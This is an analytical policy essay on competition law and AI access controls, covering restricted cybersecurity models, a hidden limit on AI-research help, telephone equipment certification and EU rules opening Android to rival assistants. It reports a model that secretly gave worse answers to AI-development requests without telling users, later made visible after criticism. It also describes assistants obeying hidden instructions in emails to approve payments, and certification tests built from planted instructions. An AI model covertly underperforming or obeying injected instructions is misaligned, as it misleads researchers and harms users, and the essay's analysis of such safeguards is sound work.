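Critics have a stronger objection about who decides what is fair. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission had to judge whether Meta's fee was too high, and it went back to a price of zero, which was easy because Meta had set that price itself. For a new model, a regulator would have no earlier price to start from. It would have to estimate the cost of serving each kind of tool while the hardware, models and tools all changed every few months. A duty to apply the same published limits to every tool avoids most of that work, because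 the provider still chooses the limits and the auditor only has to check that the provider's own tool obeys them.

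## Keeping the strongest models and AI research uses restricted

Applying the same limits to every tool doesn't help a company that can't get the model at all. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began reserving their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers. In June, Anthropic also weakened one of its models when users asked for help building advanced AI, without telling them.

A company can restrict who may use a model or what people may do with it. Neither restriction is a tying arrangement, because customers don't have to take a second product to get the first. Anthropic used both restrictions with a single model in June. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block risky work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has some of those blocks lifted, and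 only approved customers can use it.

American courts would probably treat both restrictions as refusals to supply, which are hard to challenge, especially if the company has never put the model on general sale and so hasn't ended an existing arrangement. But a restriction can help a company against its rivals. If its own security product runs on its best model and competing products have to run on a weaker one, some customers will switch to the company's product.

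### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said this was because AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

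Developers had fixed those two flaws by the time Anthropic described them, but many others had not been fixed. Project Glasswing gave defenders access to the tool first, whereas a general release would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders.

The named launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

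Google and Microsoft both compete with Anthropic in models and coding tools, so their inclusion in the programme is evidence against the idea that Anthropic designed it to weaken rivals. But they also make the browsers and operating systems that needed fixing, so Anthropic could hardly have left them out. Including a competitor it didn't need would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI was not among the named partners.

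By late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access.

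Anthropic then replaced invitations with applications. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 and, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects secure their software. Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

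| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None. Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

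All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the version Anthropic released in November. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme. The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's vetted access

A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had started in February. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised access for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed to rely on identity checks and other objective criteria that it could automate over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying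 who uses them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. In one example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in web software, to check that a fix works. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary user and suggests a safer test, but it writes the attack for a verified defender. If the defender then asks it to attack a live website, it refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group, builds the tool and tries it on a test server.

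OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be less likely to refuse than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by contrast, was stronger than any model the company sold to the public. The two companies' methods have since become more similar, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards.

The contrast was less sharp than OpenAI's language about "democratized access" suggested. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application form. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that both companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Security companies, which used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure, now also need a model company's approval.

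OpenAI also warned that it might limit its most permissive models where it couldn't see how customers used them, particularly on other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user, the user's systems and the purpose of a request. This is the same monitoring argument for integration, and an outside toolmaker could answer it by passing that information to OpenAI.

### Measuring the incentive

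Besanson's service-gap equation assumes that every customer gets the same model. For restricted models, the same working paper uses a simpler measure, the product of two numbers.

The paper's measure multiplies the capability gap by the share of paying customers who can't get the restricted model. The capability gap is the difference in score between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, divided by the restricted model's score. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, the gap is 20/80, or 0.25. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts the gap at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share at 95 percent. The result is about 0.24 to 0.38, above the paper's threshold of 0.2.

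A result above the threshold shows that Anthropic had something to gain from the restriction. When a company can't get the stronger model, its product gets worse relative to the provider's own, and some of its customers switch to the provider. This incentive is not itself a violation, and the calculation doesn't show that Anthropic acted on it or that any competitor lost a sale. The calculation may also overstate the gain, because the proof leaves out the fees that excluded customers would have paid for the stronger model.

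The result alone would also not bring Anthropic under the duties that Besanson proposes. Among other conditions, the provider must compete with its customers across several product categories. The paper scores Anthropic at 0.30 on that condition in this market, below the 0.5 at which the duties start.

The excluded share is the weaker of the two inputs. Besanson bases the 95 percent on about 12 partners, but elsewhere says Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers. Twelve out of 300,000 is 0.004 percent, so the excluded share should be almost 100 percent, and would remain so even after Anthropic admitted 200 organisations. With a gap of 0.25, Anthropic would have to admit 60,000 customers to lower the result to 0.2, although most of its customers have no reason to search operating systems for flaws.

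Counting only customers with a comparable need would make more sense. Suppose 1,000 customers do security work that requires the model, and 200 of them have access. The excluded share is then 80 percent, and with a gap of 0.25 the measure is 0.2. If Anthropic admits another 300, it falls to 0.125. The measure would then fall whenever a provider admitted more of the companies that need the model.

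The gap has also changed since April. On two cybersecurity tests for which Anthropic has published results, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3 and 89.6 percent. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, scores 67.6 and 81.3 percent with its safeguards removed. Relative to Mythos's scores, the gaps are only about 0.11 and 0.09, so the result would be below 0.2 even if nobody had access to Mythos. But ordinary customers get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, which presumably makes the gap in security work larger for them.

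### When a restriction is worth its cost

A company can have a commercial incentive to restrict a model and still be right to do it. Besanson accepts this and adds a welfare condition. In words, society's welfare is what the market produces under the restriction, minus the harm that the restriction fails to prevent:

social welfare = market welfare − E × (1 − G)

Here E is the expected harm from an unrestricted release, and G is the share of it that the restriction prevents. (The paper's appendix prints the last term with a plus sign, which would turn unprevented harm into a benefit.)

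Suppose the market is worth $100 million a year with an open release and $90 million with a restricted one, and the expected harm from an open release is $40 million. An open release then has a net value of $60 million. The restriction lowers the market's value by $10 million, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a quarter of the expected harm. Preventing half the harm would raise the net value to $70 million (90 − 20), while preventing only a fifth would lower it to $58 million (90 − 32).

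Nobody has published a figure for G, and it probably falls over time. Anthropic itself expected similar abilities to spread before long. Once attackers can get them from another model, keeping Mythos from honest customers prevents little. The argument for Project Glasswing therefore resembles Jerrold Electronics' argument for its early antenna systems, which was strong at the start but needed an end date.

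### Purpose, partners and a path to release

Besanson would presume that a restriction is a genuine safety measure if the provider publishes its reasons in advance, gives access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publishes the technical conditions for a wider release, with regular reviews. In April, Besanson judged that Anthropic had met all three requirements.

That is right about the purpose. Anthropic named the danger before it refused anyone, and described particular flaws that other people could check.

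The April verdict on the choice of partners was generous. It relied on Google and Microsoft being included. But the launch announcement told open-source maintainers how to apply and gave no general criteria for anyone else. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were included, while a smaller security company that competed with them had no way to find out how to qualify.

The October rules are much better. A firm that tests clients' defences can qualify for Red Team Access with one proof of standing, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. If it has none, it can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic still decides most cases. It can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected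 applicant's remedy is to reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

The rules are tighter for companies that want to build security products on these models. With separate approval, they can sell a defensive product whose customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but they can't yet sell one that lets customers write their own prompts. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. If its users can direct the model in ways that an outside product's customers can't, Anthropic is giving its own tool an advantage and should have to explain why the outside product is more dangerous.

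Anthropic did best on the path to release. In April it said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It didn't say what standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell how close it was. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Fable 5 went on general sale two months later, although a government order soon interrupted access. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. A company that only wanted to keep its best model from competitors would have had little reason to release it so quickly.

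### The hidden limit on AI research

When Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, they also made the model's answer worse without telling the user. By contrast, when they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 openly passed it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

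Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card released with the model. It has since revised the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, and lightly retraining it. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

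Despite those small numbers, the limit could have had a large effect on the organisations concerned. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30 percent of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). AI developers probably send far more requests than average, which would lower that share.

A hidden limit can also mislead researchers in a way that a refusal can't. If a researcher asks Fable 5 to program a new training method and gets deliberately poor code, they may conclude that the method doesn't work. They may then drop a good idea or publish a false result without suspecting the tool.

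Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also said that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing this technically would avoid helping the customers most willing to break the terms.

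Other findings in the system card make a large effect less likely. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, an outside research group, reached consistent conclusions. A developer further behind might gain more from the model's help than Anthropic does, so some risk remains, but it is much more speculative than the risk from a flaw that lets a stranger crash a server.

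The reason is also awkward under antitrust law. The argument that the public is safer if rival developers progress more slowly is close to the engineers' argument about unsafe buildings, which the Supreme Court refused to consider. Anthropic may not need the argument, since a company can often lawfully decline to help its competitors. The system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading. That label fits a commercial motive at least as well as a safety motive, though it doesn't prove that the motive was commercial.

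### The objections and the reversal

Critics reacted immediately, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the limit "secret sabotage". He said it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He worried that if a company uses the word "safety" for a rule that holds back its competitors, people will be slower to believe its warnings about bioweapons.

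In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had every right to block cybersecurity and biology requests openly, even though the false alarms were annoying. But he objected that AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier, and concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with quiet moves to entrench its lead. He could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

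Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was letting its own staff use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought this would give more power to the company already in front without slowing the frontier down.

Anthropic apologised within a day of the release, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice, while software that calls the API gets a refusal with a reason.

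In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that hiding the safeguard saved time. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes longer. A hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. This is a real trade-off, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more innocent requests. But people can probe a cybersecurity safeguard too, and Anthropic had made that one visible from the start, although the danger there was greater. It could also have released Fable 5 a little later, or without the research limit.

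### How the two restrictions compare

| | Access to Mythos | Research limit at launch | Research limit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users could see | An openly restricted model | A general notice in the system card, but nothing when it happened | A notice or refusal each time |
| Harm it was meant to prevent | Attacks through software flaws | Faster progress by less careful developers | The same |
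| Anthropic's own staff | Could use the model, as could partners that included rivals | Could use the model for AI research | The same |
| Outside review | Outside testers examined the model's hacking ability, and the US government helps review the top tier | None described | None described |

The biggest difference after the change is in how Anthropic's own staff are treated. The system card gives examples of employees using Mythos 5 for AI research, including work on steering models and on evaluation software, which goes beyond the testing that any developer has to let its employees do. If the danger is that developers without good safeguards will move too fast, the rule should depend on a developer's safeguards, not on who employs the researcher. Anthropic could let outside developers qualify by showing that their safeguards are as good as its own, much as a penetration-testing firm qualifies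 for Red Team Access. If it then turned away a developer that met the standard, it would need a commercial reason and should state that reason openly.

Making the limit visible fixed the worst of the problem. Researchers now know when Fable 5 is performing below its full ability, so they can use another model, complain about a mistake or leave the result out of an experiment. Outsiders can also test how narrow the limit is by sending a set of ordinary and frontier-development requests and publishing which ones get through.

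The change did not resolve the critics' other objections. Willison welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company with acting fast but said it had not fully restored the trust it had broken. Secrecy was never Howard's main complaint, and Anthropic's researchers can still use the model for work that it openly refuses to do for everyone else.

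## Certifying outside products instead of excluding them

A developer that loses access because its safeguards might be weak can't do much to regain it until somebody specifies how good those safeguards have to be. Makers of telephone equipment once had the same problem. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T owned most of the American telephone network and made the phones, which customers rented. It barred customers from attaching anything it hadn't supplied, saying that outside equipment could harm the network. Courts and regulators took about twenty years to replace that ban with electrical limits that any manufacturer could meet.

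### How AT&T's ban became a set of limits

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. It had no electrical parts, but AT&T treated it as a forbidden attachment. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, sided with AT&T because the cup made the speaker harder to hear at the other end. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956), noting that callers could get much the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that customers could use their phones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

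AT&T read the ruling narrowly and kept banning devices that linked its network to other systems. One was the Carterfone, a cradle that joined a phone call to a two-way radio, so an office could put a caller through to someone in an oil field. Sound passed between the handset and the cradle without any wire. The Carterfone's inventor, Thomas Carter, sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court asked the FCC to decide whether the ban was valid.

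AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and therefore needed control over everything attached to it. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still set reasonable standards and keep out devices that actually caused harm.

AT&T responded by requiring, from 1969, that customers wire their own equipment to the network only through a protective device, which AT&T supplied for a monthly fee. Equipment rented from AT&T didn't need one, so a rival's switchboard cost more to use even if it was electrically identical. A jury later found that AT&T had broken antitrust law, and in 1983 an appeals court upheld an award of about $277 million to Litton, which sold office switchboards.

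Careless connections did pose a real danger. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that they could put dangerous voltages on the telephone line, send signals that were too strong, unbalance the circuit or confuse the switching equipment. The panel thought that either protective devices or a programme of standards and certification would prevent this. The FCC chose certification in 1975, in rules known as Part 68, which covered ordinary telephones by late 1977.

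| Danger | What Part 68 required |
|---|---|
| Shocks to repair workers | Tests for hazardous voltages, including after the device had been dropped |
| Interference with other people's calls | A cap on signal strength. A modem's signal could average about an eighth of a milliwatt over three seconds |
| Noise from unbalanced lines | A minimum electrical balance between the two wires |
| Billing errors | Near silence from a modem for two seconds after it answered, while the network registered the call |

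The rules defined harm to include injury to telephone workers, damage to equipment, billing faults and worse service for other people. They left out poor sound for the user or the person on the other end, which buyers could judge for themselves.

A manufacturer had its product tested, sent the results to the FCC and received a registration number to print on the label. New equipment from AT&T had to meet the same limits. If a device caused harm, the phone company could disconnect it but had to notify the customer, allow time for a repair and explain how to complain to the FCC. In 2001 the FCC handed the technical limits to an industry council and replaced its own registration with private certification or manufacturers' declarations.

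### Equal access under the DMA

European law now gives makers of products that work with phones a similar right. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its own products use. The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system if it justifies them. A rival therefore doesn't have to prove that the gatekeeper harmed competition, or design a workable alternative, as Epic had to in its case against Apple.

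Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that most people carry one phone, so an AI assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. If the company that controls the phone's software favours its own assistant, that assistant also collects the user interactions that help it improve. Scott Morton thinks the market could tip to Google before an ordinary antitrust case ended.

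The European Commission can use specification proceedings to spell out what a gatekeeper has to do. These take six months and can't end in a fine. In March 2025, the Commission used them to tell Apple how to open iPhones to other companies' connected devices, such as smartwatches and headphones. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) sets out the Commission's reasoning. The Commission held that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Apple couldn't refuse a company simply because it was an outsider Apple didn't trust, since trust was a subjective judgement that nobody outside Apple could verify.

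The Commission also read the exception narrowly. It said lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access under Article 6(7) but had settled on integrity alone. That distinction is hard to apply. A flaw that lets a stranger take over the operating system compromises both its integrity and its security, while an app that uploads the user's messages may leave the system intact. Apple (2026) complained in its comments on the later Android case that such a narrow reading makes the safeguard "practically meaningless".

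No court has yet decided who is right. On 8 July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its status as a gatekeeper. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court ruled Apple's attack on the interoperability provision inadmissible. *Legal Corner* (2026), from the free software campaign group FSFE, stresses that the court didn't rule on the substance of Article 6(7), and Crofts (2026), in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, reports that Apple had raised the argument at the wrong time. Apple's separate case against the 2025 decision raises the issue directly. FSFE describes its intervention on the Commission's side in *Apple vs. EU Commission*.

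### What Google has to open

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to open Android to rival AI assistants. About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have Android devices, and Google's assistant, Gemini, had almost exclusive access to most of the important functions. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, and Google may require certification for five of them.

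| Feature | What a rival assistant can do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Hotword detection | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, based on the screen or location | Yes |
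| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as Bluetooth or brightness | Yes |
| System-level models | Use the AI models already on the phone | No |
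| Its own models | Install and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features because, like the April draft, it lists integration with Google's own services separately. The Commission's list appears to include this under structured integration, which covers Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps. The draft had 13 entries, including one for proactive suggestions. The Commission's list no longer has that entry, but certified assistants can still make such suggestions through context-aware intelligence.

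To use a restricted feature, an assistant has to meet conditions that Google writes. The Commission requires these conditions to be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google can't add commercial ones. According to Wolters Kluwer, the assistant must be able to reason well enough to act on a user's wishes and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with new vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking the assistant's resilience.

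Google and independent certification bodies can both assess applicants, but Google approves those bodies and appoints whoever hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm.

The main dates are:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft certification terms for comment.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.
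- 1 August 2027: Google must have opened the features, in Android 18.
- 1 August 2028: phones must be able to listen for several assistants' hotwords at the same time.

A company that submits its assistant in May should therefore get a decision before the restricted features open. Google has to provide access for free, including on other manufacturers' Android phones, and can't discourage people from using outside assistants by adding settings or warnings that it doesn't apply to its own.

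### Google's security objections

Google first replied, in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, that rival assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers vet them. This vetting helps assistants whose developers have a deal with a phone maker, but not those that users install from an app store.

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android's security at Google, make a more detailed case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They object that any app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, since ambient data isn't a restricted feature. The Commission answers that rivals will face the same rules on consent and user awareness as Google does, so the access shouldn't be as "hidden" as Google suggests. But Google has found a weak point, because the contents of the screen appear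 both under context-aware intelligence, which Google may restrict, and under ambient data, which it may not. A malicious app could use the unrestricted route to read a banking password.

Google also objects that the measures require letting users bypass certification and grant any app powers such as screen automation. Scammers do talk people into changing their settings, but Google allows a similar exception, the "advanced flow", in its own rules on unregistered apps. The same approach could work here, with a waiting period and a warning that names the power the user is about to grant. Google could fairly ask for a slower process than it uses for ordinary apps, because screen automation lets one app operate all the others.

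The blog post supports these points with figures on fraud, including an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in a year. The figures show that fraud is common, but not how much certified or uncertified assistants would add to it. Twelve outside experts endorsed the call for more consultation. At least five of them work for companies that test or certify products, which gives them relevant expertise and a possible commercial interest in more testing.

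Most of all, Google wants the final say on approving, suspending and revoking every assistant, with outside assessors only advising. It argues that Google and the phone makers have the data on new threats and will take the blame if something goes wrong. This argument is much stronger for suspension than for approval. An assistant that has started emptying bank accounts has to be stopped within minutes, and Google may be the only company able to do it. Nobody is in danger while an assessor spends four weeks on an application, so a body that doesn't compete with the applicant can make that decision.

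Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera rejected Google's privacy and security claims the day after the decision, as Hirst (2026) reports in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*. Google challenged the decision in the General Court in September, according to Sood (2026) in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. The challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadlines.

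### Should Google certify its competitors?

Other critics think Google has kept too much power. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival assistant needs most, because they let it understand what the user is doing and act on it. A rival that can't get certified can run in the background and respond when the user says its name, but can't do much after that. Wolters Kluwer also sees a contradiction with the Apple decision, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper judge whom to trust. Assessing whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities is at least partly a judgement about trust.

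The best reply is that an AI agent is much more dangerous than headphones. Hijacked headphones might leak a conversation, but an assistant that obeys hidden instructions in an email could open the banking app, copy the security code from a text message and approve a payment, all with permissions the user granted for good reasons. Wolters Kluwer itself thinks this difference in risk is the more likely explanation for the Commission's change of approach.

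That justifies a test, probably a demanding one, but it doesn't justify letting Google decide what the test requires. AT&T's protective devices also addressed real dangers, but AT&T supplied them, charged for them and exempted its own equipment. Part 68 applied the same limits to everyone, and a manufacturer could find out in its own laboratory whether its phone would pass.

"Adequately hardened" isn't yet a limit of that kind, but Google could turn it into one. Suppose assessors plant hidden instructions in 1,000 emails and web pages, and an assistant passes if it obeys no more than ten. The developer can run similar tests before applying, and Google can't fail an assistant that obeys six just because it dislikes the developer. Running more tests would make bad luck less likely to decide the result. An assistant that obeys eight in 1,000 on average would fail this test about 18 percent of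 the time, but only about 1 percent of the time with 10,000 tests and a limit of 100.

Such a test would become outdated faster than the telephone limits did, because a safe voltage stays safe, while attackers change their methods once they learn what assistants can resist. Developers might also train their assistants to recognize the test material without making them safer in general. Assessors would have to keep some of the tests secret and replace them often, which would restore some of the discretion that the limit removed. They could publish old tests after each round so that rejected developers could check the results.

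The simplest protection against an unfair test would be to put Gemini through it and publish the score. If Gemini followed 30 of the 1,000 hidden instructions, Google would have trouble defending a limit of ten for other products.

Certification could also delay updates. If the final terms require a new assessment for every new model, a rival that releases six models a year could have its latest one waiting for approval for up to 24 weeks of the year. Google would avoid that delay unless Gemini also had to wait. Assessors could instead let certified developers release updates immediately, run the standard tests themselves and report the results, with random checks to catch false reports.

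Outsiders will also find it harder to see how Google carries out the decision. According to Wolters Kluwer, the draft would have made Google supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Under the final measures, Google has to do so automatically only for the final report on each feature. The final measures also replaced several obligations to provide a particular API with obligations to achieve an equivalent result. This gives Google's engineers useful freedom but makes compliance harder to check, because a rival can test a documented API in an afternoon, while proving that two assistants get equally good results could take months.

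### Other ways to control AI tools

Android certification mainly protects users from a bad assistant. A model provider worried about misuse has a different problem, because a tool can work perfectly while its user plans a crime. Checking the tool before release won't reveal that plan, so the provider also needs some of the monitoring it would get from owning the tool.

| Design | What monitoring it preserves | Cost to a small developer | Where it fails |
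|---|---|---|---|
| Certification by a regulator | A check before release | Testing, paperwork and perhaps a long wait | Standards fall behind the technology |
| Certification by an independent body | The same, with regular retesting | A fee for each assessment | Developers may choose the most lenient assessor |
| Certification by the platform | The same, informed by the platform's data on attacks | Perhaps no fee, but a competitor sees the product early | The platform gains by refusing rivals |
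| Logs and incident reports | Records of actions, and review after harm | Storage, and staff to investigate | A dishonest toolmaker leaves things out |
| Revocable credentials | Identity and suspension | Very little | Thieves use someone else's credential |
| Sandboxing | Blocking actions before they happen | Little, if the operating system supplies it | Harm can come from an action the user allowed |

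A regulator, unlike a platform, gains nothing by failing a product, and it could use existing rules. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposes open access at the level of ordinary apps, with deeper access only for products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, is generally critical of the DMA, but its proposal would take the decision about deeper access away from Google. However, suitable standards barely exist. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that a European baseline standard for securing AI, published in December 2025, doesn't yet address the particular risks of agents. The FCC took seven years to get from *Carterfone* to Part 68, with a much more settled technology.

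Independent certifiers could start sooner, but somebody has to choose and pay them. Developers would give more business to lenient laboratories, and a platform might drop a laboratory that approved too many of the platform's rivals. A regulator could reduce both pressures by accrediting the laboratories and assigning applicants to them at random. Flat fees would still burden small companies more than large ones. If each user pays €10 a month, a €50,000 assessment would take about 42 percent of the annual revenue of a toolmaker with 1,000 users, and 0.04 percent for a toolmaker with a million users.

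Logs come closest to replacing the telemetry that a provider gets from its own harness. A provider could require outside harnesses to record each command, the files it changed and whether the user approved it, and to report serious incidents within, say, three days. To make tampering visible, each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting an entry would break the chain. The fingerprints would not reveal an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. A random inspection might catch a false entry by running a known task through the harness and comparing the log with what happened.

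Toolmakers have good reason to worry about who reads these logs, which would contain their customers' code and show a competitor how their product works. They could keep the logs and hand over only the sessions that the provider's server-side classifiers flag. The provider would then fail to catch misuse that shows up only on the user's device, unless the harness also ran a detector there.

Credentials for registered tools are easy to issue, and a provider can cancel one in seconds. But if five people abuse a coding tool with 50,000 users, cancelling the tool's credential also cuts off the other 49,995. Giving each user a separate credential lets the provider block only the five. The provider doesn't need to learn their names if the toolmaker keeps them. The Part 68 procedure is a sensible model for the more drastic step of suspending a whole tool. A provider could do so in an emergency,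 tell the toolmaker why, restore access once the fault is repaired, and let a third party hear any appeal.

Credentials work only if the provider promises to give access to credentialed tools that follow the rules. Otherwise, developers benefit from hiding their tools' identity, as OpenCode and Perplexity did.

Sandboxing limits what a tool can do without relying on anyone's honesty. A coding agent confined to one folder can't delete the rest of the disk, whatever its maker intended or whatever instructions it read on a web page. But useful agents need dangerous permissions, and an assistant allowed to send email can send the wrong email. Sandboxing also does little to protect other people from a user who misuses the tool.

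Apple's comments on the draft Android measures suggest a more flexible version. A rival's assistant would send each request to a trusted agent inside the operating system instead of operating other apps directly. The agent would check that the user wanted the action and then carry it out. This could stop a hijacked assistant from approving a payment even if it had permission to use the banking app. But the operating system's owner could see what its rivals' customers ask for, and rivals' assistants could do only what the agent supported. As with AT&T's protective device, the safeguard would be fairer if the owner's own assistant had to go through it too.

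## How safety rules can protect established firms

Government rules can protect the companies that already dominate a market, even though a government has no rival product to sell. The government may also rely on those companies' advice when it writes the rules.

### Fixed costs and familiar methods

Some duties cost about the same however big the company is. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to do testing and reporting that cost $10 million a year. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $50 million and 0.05 percent for one with sales of $20 billion, so the small firm would have to raise its prices far more to recover the money. If it had been making a 15 percent profit and left its prices unchanged, it would now lose $2.5 million a year.

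A large company may therefore welcome a rule that costs it money, because the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. A duty whose cost grows with sales doesn't have this effect. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would cost the small firm $500,000 and the large one $200 million.

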